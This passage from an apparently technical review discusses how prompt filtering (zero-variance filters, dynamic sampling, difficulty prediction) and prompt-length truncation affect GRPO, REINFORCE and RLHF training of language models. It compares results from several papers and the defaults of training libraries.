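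| Prompt source | Average score, chosen answers | Average score, rejected answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena Human Preference | 17.06 | 12.08 | 4.98 |
| HelpSteer3 | 9.60 | 2.95 | 6.65 |
| HH-RLHF | −4.23 | −8.41 | 4.18 |

The reward model seemed to separate good from bad answers best on HelpSteer3, which had the widest gap. But during training on its prompts, reward rose slowly and the policy got worse at scientific reasoning and instruction following. Chang and colleagues concluded that the reward model could not reliably score the policy's own answers to such varied and complex requests. Instruction-following and agent prompts were unsuitable for the same reason. These failures occurred on hard prompts, which a filter that keeps low-scoring prompts could easily select.

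The HH-RLHF prompts also hurt performance at first, most visibly in coding and instruction following. The team then dropped examples whose stored answers were empty or degenerate and used the remaining 75,815 of 112,052 prompts for the final run. The win rate rose from 83.1 to 89.1 on Arena-Hard's difficult prompts and from 38.6 to 53.0 on creative writing, while the other benchmarks they monitored changed by at most 1.3 points. It is unclear how much the filtering contributed, because the final run also had a length penalty and the team gives no figures for the failed runs.

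In an earlier stage of the same project, Chang and colleagues trained the model to search the web, using questions that it solved only some of the time, in some cases as rarely as once in eight attempts. A language model graded the answers and could give partial credit. Often only one of 16 answers to such a question scores higher than the others. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, so a small lead that may be a grading error counts as much as a full success. In a paired comparison, the run without this division scored between 55.8% and 64.8% on held-out questions, and the run with it between 49.7% and 58.7%. Selecting harder prompts makes a lone high score more common, so developers who do this with a noisy grader have more reason to leave out the division.

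## Prompt filtering when answers can be checked

Most experiments on prompt filtering, and all of those in this section, use checkable rewards. These make a prompt's difficulty easy to measure, because the trainer can sample, for example, eight answers and calculate the share that are right, called the pass rate. The most common filter removes zero-variance prompts, whose answers are all right or all wrong and so give GRPO and RLOO no reward signal.

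Learned reward models seldom give exact ties, so this filter would remove almost nothing in RLHF. A developer would instead have to choose a minimum spread of scores, which would depend on the reward model's scale. Two kinds of finding carry over better, because under either kind of reward the number of useful prompts in a batch affects training and a lucky answer can push the policy in the wrong direction.

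### Plain REINFORCE and prompts that the policy always fails

Xiong and colleagues trained two models on a pool of about 860,000 maths problems, with rewards of +1 and −1. For GRPO and RAFT, they sampled four answers per prompt. They compared the standard algorithms with Reinforce-Rej, which is plain REINFORCE without the zero-variance prompts. RAFT++ is RAFT with PPO's clipping and a correction for answers sampled from a slightly older policy. They tuned each algorithm, and the table shows its average accuracy on three maths benchmarks.

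| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| REINFORCE | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Reinforce-Rej | 56.4 | 28.5 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |

Reinforce-Rej closes the whole gap between REINFORCE and GRPO without subtracting the mean reward or dividing by the standard deviation. Xiong and colleagues trained Llama with several variants of REINFORCE and compared their rewards during training. Removing prompts with only wrong answers raised the reward most, while removing only those with all answers right did little. Removing both kinds, as Reinforce-Rej does, gave a slightly higher reward and kept the policy's answers more varied. Dividing by the standard deviation as well added little. The researchers conclude that most of GRPO's lead over REINFORCE comes from ignoring prompts that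 the model always answers wrong.

One of their variants does not fit this explanation. Subtracting each prompt's mean reward also cancels the all-wrong prompts, since −1 minus −1 is zero. Yet this variant reached no higher reward than plain REINFORCE and moved further from the starting model. GRPO differs from it mainly in dividing by the standard deviation, so if centring alone gains nothing, GRPO's 4.2-point gain implies that the division should matter after all. The ablation consists of training curves for only one model, so variation between runs could explain the contradiction.

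The formulas show what the filter removes. Let $p$ be the policy's success rate on a prompt and $G$ the number of sampled answers. With rewards of +1 and −1, REINFORCE's average update on the prompt is $2\nabla_\theta p$, and the groups with only wrong answers contribute

$$(1-p)^{G-1}\,\nabla_\theta p$$

of it, because making wrong answers less probable makes right ones more probable. With four answers and a success rate of 5%, that is 43% of the total. Dropping all-wrong groups therefore removes real signal about hard prompts. It also removes a lot of noise, since such a group lowers the probability of four answers without any sign of what should replace them. If the policy can never solve the prompt, $\nabla_\theta p$ is zero and the whole push is noise. Xiong and colleagues' results suggest that the noise did more harm than the signal did good.

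The result also depends on the reward values. With rewards of 1 and 0, plain REINFORCE gets no gradient from prompts whose answers are all wrong, even without a filter, but it raises the probability of every answer to prompts whose answers are all correct. With a learned reward model, it can lower the probability of every answer to a prompt because the prompt's reward offset is low. A zero-variance filter would miss such a prompt because its answers' scores differ.

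### Filtering before GRPO training

If GRPO already ignores zero-variance prompts, removing them beforehand should change little. *Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) tested this on Qwen3-4B-Base with program-generated counting problems. In each problem, the model must filter and transform a range of whole numbers, then compute a result such as a sum or a median. Chaudhry registered the hypotheses and success criterion before training and ran each main setting with three random seeds.

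The mixed set had 100 prompts, split about evenly among easy, medium and hard for the base model. The curated set kept the 73 prompts that the base model had answered correctly in one to seven of eight attempts. Chaudhry trained on each set with GRPO and with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which drew its answers from the base model once, before training. The table shows accuracy on 300 held-out problems.

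| Training prompts | GRPO | Rejection-sampling fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 67.3 | 67.3 |
| 100 easy | 74.3 | 65.9 |
| 100 mixed | 78.8 | 69.6 |
| 73 curated | 77.8 | 66.9 |

With curation, accuracy was 1.0 point lower for GRPO (95% interval for the change, −3.7 to +1.7) and 2.7 points lower for rejection-sampling fine-tuning (−5.2 to 0). The GRPO comparison was not one of the three registered comparisons. Chaudhry also found that testing the same model on a different machine could change its accuracy by up to 2.3 points, so the results do not show that curation reduces accuracy.

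Curation had a small effect because GRPO already ignores groups with identical rewards, which give no training signal. In the first 25 steps on the mixed set, 26–29% of groups had identical rewards, close to the 27% of prompts that curation removed. In the last 25 steps, the share was 61–70%. More than half of these late groups must have come from prompts that gave a signal at the start, so a filter applied once before training could not have caught them.

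Curation removed prompts that were useful for rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Of the 27 removed prompts, 20 were hard ones with no correct answer among the first eight samples. When Chaudhry sampled 192 answers to every prompt, only five of the 100 prompts had no correct answer, so at least 15 of the 20 hard prompts had correct solutions to learn from. Eight failed attempts are therefore weak evidence that a policy cannot solve a problem.

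Chaudhry predicted that curation would give rejection-sampling fine-tuning most of GRPO's advantage, but GRPO led by 10.9 points on the curated set. By contrast, RAFT++ nearly matched GRPO in Xiong and colleagues' experiments, where it sampled new answers from the current policy throughout training. When Chaudhry resampled answers over three rounds, rejection-sampling fine-tuning recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points.

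A control run with random rewards makes the GRPO results more credible. Its accuracy fell to 47.7%, from 67.3% for the base model. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, random rewards had instead raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21 points. They attributed that gain to an effect of clipping, which could not occur in Chaudhry's run because it made only one update per batch of answers. The control had a single seed, but a loss of almost 20 points is far larger than the spread between seeds in the other runs.

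### DAPO's dynamic sampling

DAPO, a GRPO variant, filters prompts during training with a procedure called dynamic sampling. It samples a group of answers to each prompt, drops the prompts whose answers all receive the same reward, and keeps drawing new prompts until the batch is full. This could help by keeping the number of useful prompts in each update steady or by raising final accuracy, and an experiment can find the first benefit without the second.

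Suppose a batch has 16 prompts and each has a 40% chance of giving mixed rewards. On average 6.4 prompts contribute to the update, but in about one batch in five, fewer than 4 or more than 8 do. If the loss is an average over all answers, the zero-variance groups (those whose answers all get the same reward) also shrink the update. Dropping them from the average restores its size. Refilling the batch with mixed-reward prompts also keeps the number of useful prompts constant.

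Refilling requires generating more answers. If a share $q$ of prompts gives mixed rewards, filling a batch of $B$ takes about $B/q$ prompts. Late in training, Chaudhry saw 61–70% of groups with identical rewards, and at that rate the trainer would generate 2.6 to 3.3 times as many answers. Ordinary GRPO with a batch of $B/q$ prompts would get the same number of useful groups on average from the same amount of generation. Dynamic sampling therefore provides no information that a larger batch would not, but it keeps the number of useful groups steadier and lets the gradient step skip the rest.

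Su, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Klear-Reasoner*, compared training with and without zero-variance groups, and did not refill the batch after dropping them. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose steadily with the filter and fluctuated considerably without it, even though the training reward grew smoothly in both runs. The evidence is one pair of curves on a 30-problem test. A different learning rate might also have produced some of the same benefit, because the loss averages over all tokens and the unfiltered run therefore took smaller updates.

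*Cost-Aware Learning* (Mohri, Globerson and colleagues, 2026) reports no benefit from refilling the batch after filtering. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, ordinary GRPO averaged 71.2 over four maths benchmarks, and GRPO with refilled batches averaged 70.6. Nearly all of the difference came from competition problems, where accuracy was 61.3 without the filter and 58.1 with it. Mohri and colleagues tested the filter only at this model size and left it out of their experiments with larger models.

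Mohri and colleagues found another way to avoid spending gradient steps on answers with no advantage. After generating a batch, they drew answers from it with probability proportional to

$$\frac{|A_i|}{\sqrt{c_i}}$$

where $A_i$ is the advantage and $c_i$ the combined length of the prompt and answer. Answers with zero advantage are never drawn, and a correction to the weights of the others compensates for the uneven sampling. The average score rose from 71.2 to 74.0 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but only from 77.4 to 77.9 at 4 billion parameters and from 78.5 to 78.8 at 8 billion. The 8-billion-parameter model matched the best competition score of ordinary GRPO with 51% fewer tokens in the gradient step. That saving does not include the cost of generating answers, which this method does not reduce directly.

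Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) report the least favourable result for dynamic sampling in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* When they counted every generated token, including those in discarded groups, dynamic sampling scored 1.8 points lower than ordinary GRPO at the same token budget (interval 0.8 to 2.7). They used small Qwen3 models and batches of eight prompts. Ordinary GRPO could make more updates with the same tokens, which probably mattered more in short runs than having extra useful prompts per update.

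In the ScaleRL runs, putting zero-variance prompts back made no clear difference to the finished recipe. Together with the results above, this gives little evidence that dynamic sampling raises GRPO's final accuracy. The evidence that it makes training steadier is slightly better, but comes mainly from Su and colleagues' curves.

### Choosing prompts before generating answers

A filter can use less compute by predicting which prompts will be useful before the policy answers them. Singh and colleagues tested this approach on six Qwen and Llama models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. At each step, they drew 24 candidate prompts and used a simple regression on the policy's internal activations to predict its success rate on each. They trained on the six prompts with predicted rates closest to 50% and two others chosen at random.

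With the same number of generated tokens, the filter raised accuracy by 1.7 points for Qwen3-0.6B and 0.8 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B, averaged over 54 and 60 seeds respectively. At equal training time, the gains were 1.0 and 0.5 points. Choosing eight of the same 24 candidates at random did not reproduce these gains. The other four models showed no significant gain on the same problems.

In every setting that used the standard learning rate, the filter increased the share of groups with mixed rewards by 8 to 19 points, which is the usual argument for such filters, but accuracy did not improve most where that share rose most. Whether the policy was likely to fail the average candidate prompt predicted the improvement better. Choosing prompts with a success rate near 50% makes the training set easier if the policy usually fails and harder if it usually succeeds. Singh and colleagues noticed this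 pattern after their first experiments and then registered six tests of it, five of which agreed. Two of these tests aimed the filter at a success rate of 25% instead of 50%. Accuracy was lower than with the original filter by 2.8 points on Qwen3-0.6B and 1.0 on Qwen2.5-1.5B, enough to remove the original filter's gain.

The filter mostly made training faster. On both models where it helped, it reached ordinary GRPO's final accuracy with 78% of the tokens. When Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B for twice as long, the filter's lead shrank from 1.9 points to 0.5, which is within the margin of error. Doubling GRPO's learning rate on that model gave the same accuracy as the filter. Researchers who compare a filter with a poorly tuned baseline can therefore mistake faster learning for better prompts.

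In *Prompt Replay*, Baroian and Berger (2026) saw a similar early gain on larger models. They stored prompts with pass rates between 25% and 75% and reused them later, with newly generated answers, for up to three quarters of each batch. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B improved faster at first, but their accuracy then levelled off and ordinary training caught up. Baroian and Berger think they reused prompts too aggressively. They also warn against testing such methods only on Qwen2.5-Math, because their results on it did not generalise to other model families.

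That warning applies to *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), which reports that Qwen2.5-Math models learned more from easy and medium prompts than from the full set. A prompt counted as hard if the base model failed it in all eight attempts. Training on a single hard prompt sometimes improved accuracy on other problems, but many of the hard prompts sharply reduced it. In one case the policy answered a geometry problem with just "40" and received the full reward without any reasoning, because the answer happened to be right.

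Dynamic sampling does not protect against this. It drops a hard prompt when every answer is wrong but keeps it when one guess is correct, and GRPO then gives that lucky guess extra weight because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards.

The best filter also depends on the algorithm. In *ReNCE*, Zhang and Stratos (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with a method that splits each prompt's answers into a top-scoring group and the rest, then makes each top answer more probable relative to the rest. They compared ordinary zero-variance filtering with a stricter rule that also dropped prompts with more than half of their answers in the top group.

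| Algorithm | Zero-variance filter | Stricter filter |
|---|---|---|
| ReNCE | 58.9 | 63.0 |
| DAPO | 61.8 | 61.5 |

The stricter filter raised ReNCE's average over six benchmarks by 4.1 points but barely changed DAPO's. Zhang and Stratos suggest that easy prompts give ReNCE too few wrong answers to contrast with the right ones. About two thirds of the gain comes from two AIME tests with 30 problems each, and they report no run without a filter. Still, ReNCE with the looser filter improved at first and then got worse, which fits their view that ReNCE needs the stricter one.

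A zero-variance filter can also fail easily with their reward, which gave a wrong answer 0.1 if it was in the required box and 0 otherwise. If all eight answers are wrong but four are boxed, the rewards differ and the prompt passes the filter. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which gives the boxed answers an advantage of +1, the same as right answers get in a group split evenly between right and wrong. Partial credit thus makes checkable rewards more like learned ones, which normally differ slightly between answers to the same prompt.

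Sometimes every answer to a prompt is marked wrong because the checker is faulty. Su and colleagues found flawed test cases in public programming datasets that reject correct programs. They kept only problems that the stronger model DeepSeek-R1 could solve often enough in 16 attempts, and the resulting policy did better on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. A zero-variance filter removes a problem with faulty tests only if they reject every answer. If they reject only some of the correct programs, the group has mixed rewards and GRPO trains on the incorrect ones.

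### Learning from zero-variance prompts

Dropping all-wrong prompts prevents the policy from learning from the problems it finds hardest, so some methods try to get a signal from them. RL-ZVP gives every answer in an all-correct group a positive advantage and every answer in an all-wrong group a negative one, scaled at each token according to the policy's uncertainty there. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* describes this approach as entropy-guided advantage shaping and tests two alternatives. One assigns zero-variance groups a substitute reward based on features of the model's internal activations that are associated with reasoning. The other rewrites hard problems so that the policy reasons backwards, which makes a correct answer more likely.

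When every answer to a prompt is wrong, RL-ZVP makes all of them less probable. A similar update hurt plain REINFORCE in Xiong and colleagues' experiments. RL-ZVP scales its update by the policy's uncertainty at each token, which is meant to confine the update to tokens where it is informative. Whether this works better than dropping the prompts depends on how well uncertainty identifies mistakes, and it can miss those the policy makes confidently.

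Another approach adds information to the prompt. In *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (Lee, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a small model that fails a question more than half the time gets up to two extra versions of it. One contains a correct answer from a 27-billion-parameter teacher model and one of the small model's wrong answers, with neither labeled. The other lists the small model's wrong answers, labeled as wrong. The small model answers these versions too, and is trained on those answers together with its answers to the original question. The teacher's text appears only in the prompt, and the small model is not trained to reproduce it. The method also stores hard questions and repeats them.

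| Average on 16 image-and-text benchmarks | 0.8 billion parameters | 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.0 | 56.8 |
| GRPO | 43.8 | 58.7 |
| GRPO with repeated hard questions | 45.5 | 59.2 |
| Full method | 50.3 | 62.0 |

Repeating hard questions alone gave a modest gain, and the extra prompts gave a much larger one. Hard questions can therefore be worth keeping if the policy gets help with them. But the help comes from a much larger model, so the result does not show that GRPO would improve by keeping the same questions without that help.

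### Which algorithms need a filter

Plain REINFORCE most clearly needs an explicit filter, at least with rewards of +1 and −1. Plain REINFORCE++ may need one for the same reason, because it subtracts the batch mean instead of each prompt's own mean. If 70% of the answers in a batch are right, every answer to an all-wrong prompt gets an advantage of about −1.5. REINFORCE++ samples only one answer per prompt by default, so identifying zero-variance prompts requires generating more answers or measuring pass rates beforehand. None of these experiments compared plain REINFORCE++ with and without a filter.

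The group-baseline variant of REINFORCE++ assigns zero advantage to responses in zero-variance groups, but these groups still lower the batch-wide standard deviation, which enlarges the other advantages. Lee and colleagues exclude these groups when calculating the standard deviation and report that handling them incorrectly lowers accuracy. Developers can exclude them from this calculation without removing any prompts from the dataset.

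GRPO and RLOO have little need for a zero-variance filter, which mainly saves computing time. Even that saving is uncertain when the trainer has to generate answers before it can discard them. The experiments here cover GRPO and its close relatives, but the conclusion extends to RLOO because its advantages are also zero when all of a prompt's rewards are equal. Wan and colleagues improved an RLOO-trained agent by trimming its prompt set, but they also removed questions with faulty reference answers and changed the mix of difficulty.

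Rejection-sampling fine-tuning on correct answers automatically skips prompts for which every sampled answer is wrong, and in Chaudhry's experiment it did not benefit from further curation. Online DPO needs a better and a worse answer to form a pair, so it also has to skip prompts whose answers all score the same. The effect of filtering on PPO is harder to judge. A good critic should learn to predict low reward on a prompt that the policy never solves, which would bring the advantages close to zero. Xiong and colleagues found that PPO trailed GRPO on both of their models, but they did not test whether filtering would have narrowed the gap.

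## Prompt length limits and the choices made in published training recipes

A prompt that passes every filter may still be too long. Training software often limits the number of tokens in a prompt, and developers must shorten or drop any prompt over the limit. Suppose a prompt consists of an instruction to answer in French (10 tokens), a lease (560 tokens), a question about the lease (20 tokens) and a marker for the start of the policy's answer (5 tokens). With a limit of 512 tokens, this 595-token prompt is 83 tokens too long.

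| Treatment | What goes missing | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Cut from the left | The instruction and the first 73 tokens of the lease | An answer in the wrong language |
| Cut from the right | The marker, the question and the last 58 tokens of the lease | More lease text, or a guess at the question |
| Cut from the middle | 83 tokens of the lease | A good answer, unless it depends on the missing clause |
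| Drop | The whole prompt | No practice on this lease |

Cutting a prompt from the right removes the marker only if the software has already applied the chat template, which adds the markers that separate system instructions, user messages and answers. These markers also take up tokens, so Chang and colleagues applied the template before measuring their supervised fine-tuning examples for Rufus-Air against the length cap. A cut from the right would also remove other short control text, such as the flag that Wang and colleagues put at the end of the user's message in Nemotron-Cascade to switch the policy's reasoning on or off.

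When truncation removes the question from a prompt, the damage depends on the type of reward. A program that checks answers will mark nearly all of them wrong, so GRPO and RLOO mostly get no reward signal from the prompt, and a filter based on pass rates will probably remove it by accident. A learned reward model that reads the same truncated text still gives the answers different scores. GRPO turns those differences into full-sized updates, and the missing question can't be detected from the scores.

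Dropping long prompts avoids training on truncated ones but changes the mix of tasks. In Rufus-Air's reasoning data, the puzzles average 688 tokens and the maths problems average 110. Dropping prompts over 512 tokens would probably remove many of the puzzles and almost none of the maths problems.

*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) describes a gentler way to shorten long prompts. The paper reproduces an early OpenAI project that trained models to summarise Reddit posts. Each prompt contains the forum, the title and the post, then ends with "TL;DR:" to cue the policy to start the summary. If a prompt exceeds 512 tokens, the software removes the last paragraph of the post and keeps everything else.

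In their example, this shortens a prompt from 519 tokens to 449, ten times the reduction needed. Cutting just seven tokens from the right would have damaged or removed "TL;DR:", and cutting them from the left would have removed most of the forum's name. But the removed paragraph contained the story's ending. A human summary of the full post may mention that ending, and fine-tuning on such a summary would teach the policy to invent details.

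No published experiment appears to compare truncating overlong prompts with discarding them in otherwise identical RLHF runs. The effects described here are therefore inferred from how the methods work, and their size is unknown.

### When the reward model reads a different text

Different length limits for the policy and the reward model can also distort the reward. Suppose the policy receives a full 1,900-token prompt, but the reward model accepts only 2,048 tokens for the prompt and answer together. A 100-token answer fits, but a 400-token answer exceeds the limit by 252 tokens. Truncating from the right then removes the end of the answer, including the end-of-answer token from which many scalar reward models take the score.

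Huang and colleagues read their reward models' output at every token and found that it was almost always negative before the end of the answer. In one example, the output was 0.65 at the end-of-answer token and mostly between −7 and −4 at the earlier tokens shown. If other reward models behave similarly, a good answer that is cut off can score far below a poor one that fits within the length limit.

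With RLOO or GRPO, this fault would push the policy towards answers of at most 148 tokens on this prompt, whatever their quality. If every answer to a prompt lost its ending, both algorithms would cancel out the shared part of the drop in score. Plain REINFORCE++ would make all those answers less probable, because it compares them with answers to other prompts.

If the reward model's software cuts from the left instead, it may remove the instruction to answer in French. The reward model may then score an English answer higher, which trains the policy to ignore the instruction. Changing the baseline or normalisation cannot fix this, because the reward model ranks the answers in the wrong order. It is also harmful if the reward model receives the whole lease but the policy does not, because training then rewards the policy for guessing details that were missing from its input.

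Different chat templates can cause a mismatch even when everything fits. Language models store text as numbered tokens, and the same number can stand for different text in two models. *Config Explanation* (updated October 2026), part of the documentation for the open-source training library verl, tells users whose policy and reward model have different templates to convert the tokens back to plain text and then apply the reward model's template. Otherwise, the reward model receives role markers from the wrong template, or even different words if the two models also number their tokens differently.

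Chang and colleagues warn that in long conversations with tools, reapplying the template at every turn can silently change earlier turns, so the policy is trained on text that it never received or generated. They avoid this by storing the exact tokens from each turn. They also shorten tool results to a fixed limit before passing them to the policy, so that long logs do not fill its context.

### What training software does by default

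The main open-source libraries treat overlong prompts differently, and their defaults have changed. In an older version of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, GRPO has a default prompt limit of 512 tokens and cuts longer prompts from the left. The GRPO settings in the 2026 version no longer include a prompt limit, and users who generate answers with vLLM have to make its context large enough for the longest prompt plus the answer. The same dataset can give different results in the two versions of TRL, because the older one may have removed the system instructions from the start of long prompts.

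verl also has a default limit of 512 tokens, but it stops with an error when a prompt is longer. Users can raise the limit, filter out long prompts, or choose a cut from the left, right or middle. An error is a safer default than a silent cut because it forces the user to decide. An older version of verl's *Config Explanation* recommended cutting from the left for large datasets, because filtering them could take a long time. That advice was about convenience, and it put the system instructions at risk.

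*Common CLI Options* for OpenRLHF, a third library, lists one length setting for the data and another for generated answers. OpenRLHF's *Quick Start* example sets them to 8,192 and 4,096 tokens. Anyone who moves a dataset between libraries has to check whether each limit covers the prompt alone or the prompt and answer together.

In DPO training, TRL now applies a single length limit to the prompt and answer together. Hugging Face's *Reducing Memory Usage* advises users to filter or shorten overlong texts before training. Suppose the limit is 1,024 tokens, the prompt has 900, the preferred answer 300 and the rejected answer 100. Truncating the end leaves 124 tokens of the preferred answer and all of the rejected one, so DPO compares an unfinished answer with a complete one. If the prompt alone fills the limit, no answer tokens remain. Both log-ratios in the DPO loss are then zero whatever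 the policy does, so the pair contributes no gradient.

Other defaults affect sensitivity to the reward model more directly. TRL's GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each prompt's rewards and sets the KL coefficient to zero. These defaults may work well with a maths checker. With a learned reward model, however, the division amplifies small scoring errors, and there is no penalty to keep the policy near its starting point. verl's default algorithm is PPO with $\lambda = 1$, the value that worked best for Ahmadian and colleagues, but it also leaves the KL penalty off. A comment in its configuration file suggests switching the penalty on for GRPO.

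### Prompts and rewards in published recipes

Rufus-Air is useful because one team trained one model in eight stages and documented the prompts and rewards for each. The table compares three of its stages with the summarisation project. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that applies clipping to whole answers instead of single tokens.

| Recipe and stage | Algorithm | Reward | Prompts kept | Length limit |
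|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, summaries | PPO | Reward model trained on human preferences | Posts with reference summaries of at most 48 tokens | 512 tokens per prompt |
| Chang and colleagues, reasoning | GSPO | Programs that check answers | Solved by a stronger model; policy solves some, but no more than 80% of attempts | 30,000 tokens per answer |
| Chang and colleagues, coding | GSPO | Unit tests | Solved by a stronger model; policy fails at least one of four attempts | 64,000, later 128,000 tokens per answer |
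| Chang and colleagues, RLHF | GRPO | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Stored answers not empty or degenerate | 30,000 tokens per answer |

The team filtered prompts by difficulty in the reasoning and coding stages but not in RLHF, where a learned score has no natural passing threshold. For RLHF, the team judged each prompt by the answers stored with it in the dataset, although training used only the prompt.

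The reasoning and coding filters also differ from each other. For reasoning, the team sampled 16 answers to each of 1,024 prompts at every step and kept only groups with an average reward above 0 and at most 0.8. This removes more than just zero-variance prompts. For example, the filter discards a group with 14 right answers out of 16, even though GRPO would give each wrong answer an advantage of about −2.6.

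For coding, the team filtered the problems once, before training, and kept those that the policy had failed in all four attempts, because it might solve them later. Four attempts give only a rough estimate of difficulty. If the policy solves a problem 80% of the time, there is a 41% chance that it succeeds in all four attempts and the problem is removed.

Chang and colleagues conclude that progress in the reasoning stage depended more on choosing prompts than on a new training objective. The stage raised accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from 68.2% to 73.5%. Accuracy on two AIME maths tests fell by 2.6 and 2.8 points, within the variation the team saw when it tested the same model twice. These figures compare the trained model with its starting point rather than with a run on unfiltered prompts, so they don't show how much the filtering contributed. It may have contributed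 less than the team concludes, because the controlled experiments on GRPO found little benefit from filtering.

Length limits on answers also affected training. In the reasoning and coding stages, the team left unfinished answers out of the loss. This avoids penalizing an answer for its length, but it also removes the longest attempts from training. In the coding stage, 11–28% of answers in each batch reached the first limit. After the team doubled the limit, fewer than 0.1% reached it, and accuracy on LiveCodeBench rose from 74.5% to a peak of 75.9%. Training also continued for ten more steps, so the longer limit may not explain the whole gain.

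The RLHF stage used a length penalty that lowers the score of an overlong answer only if the reward model's score is positive, so its effect depends on an arbitrary zero point. Suppose an overlong answer scores 2, a short one scores 1.5 and the penalty is 1. The overlong answer drops to 1, so the short one ranks higher. If the reward model's offset for that prompt had been 3 lower, the scores would have been −1 and −1.5. The penalty would not have applied, and the overlong answer would have ranked higher.

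GRPO normally removes this arbitrary offset, but this recipe applies the penalty before that happens. It is unclear how often the penalty applied, because the answers stored with the chosen prompts had negative average scores but the policy's own answers may have scored higher. A developer who copies this recipe with another reward model could get a different preference for length, even if the two reward models rank all answers identically.

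### RLHF first or last

For Rufus-Air, Chang and colleagues ran RLHF as the last reinforcement learning stage because they considered the learned reward the easiest to hack and wanted to limit the policy's exposure to it. They also wanted to shorten final answers, which had grown longer in earlier stages without becoming more useful. For Nemotron-Cascade, Wang and colleagues ran RLHF first. They report that it made answers less wordy and improved reasoning, and that later training on checkable rewards rarely undid earlier gains.

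Both orders produced strong models, but the recipes also differ in their starting models, prompts and reward models. Wang and colleagues got their best RLHF results with a reward model of 72 billion parameters, while Rufus-Air used one with 8 billion. A reward model that is harder to hack might make it safer to run RLHF early, but neither team tested this by reversing its order. Chang and colleagues did test one smaller choice and found that instruction-following training produced larger gains after the reasoning stage than directly after supervised fine-tuning.

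A published training recipe is good evidence that its choices can work together and that the team found certain precautions worthwhile, but it rarely shows which choice caused the result. Rufus-Air scored 53.0 on creative writing after RLHF, while GLM-4.5-Air, the developer's own release built on the same base model, scored 60.3. On difficult prompts, Rufus-Air scored 89.1 and GLM-4.5-Air scored 55.0. The reward model, prompts, length penalty and earlier stages could each have contributed to these differences. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that some of their conclusions rest on training experience rather than full ablations.

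An algorithm's popularity in such recipes is even weaker evidence that it is robust, because teams also choose algorithms for their cost and the software available. According to Hugging Face's *Releases*, version 0.26.0 of TRL moved PPO and online DPO to an experimental module and added support for training agents with GRPO. A developer might choose GRPO for that support alone, without comparing how the algorithms respond to a different reward model.
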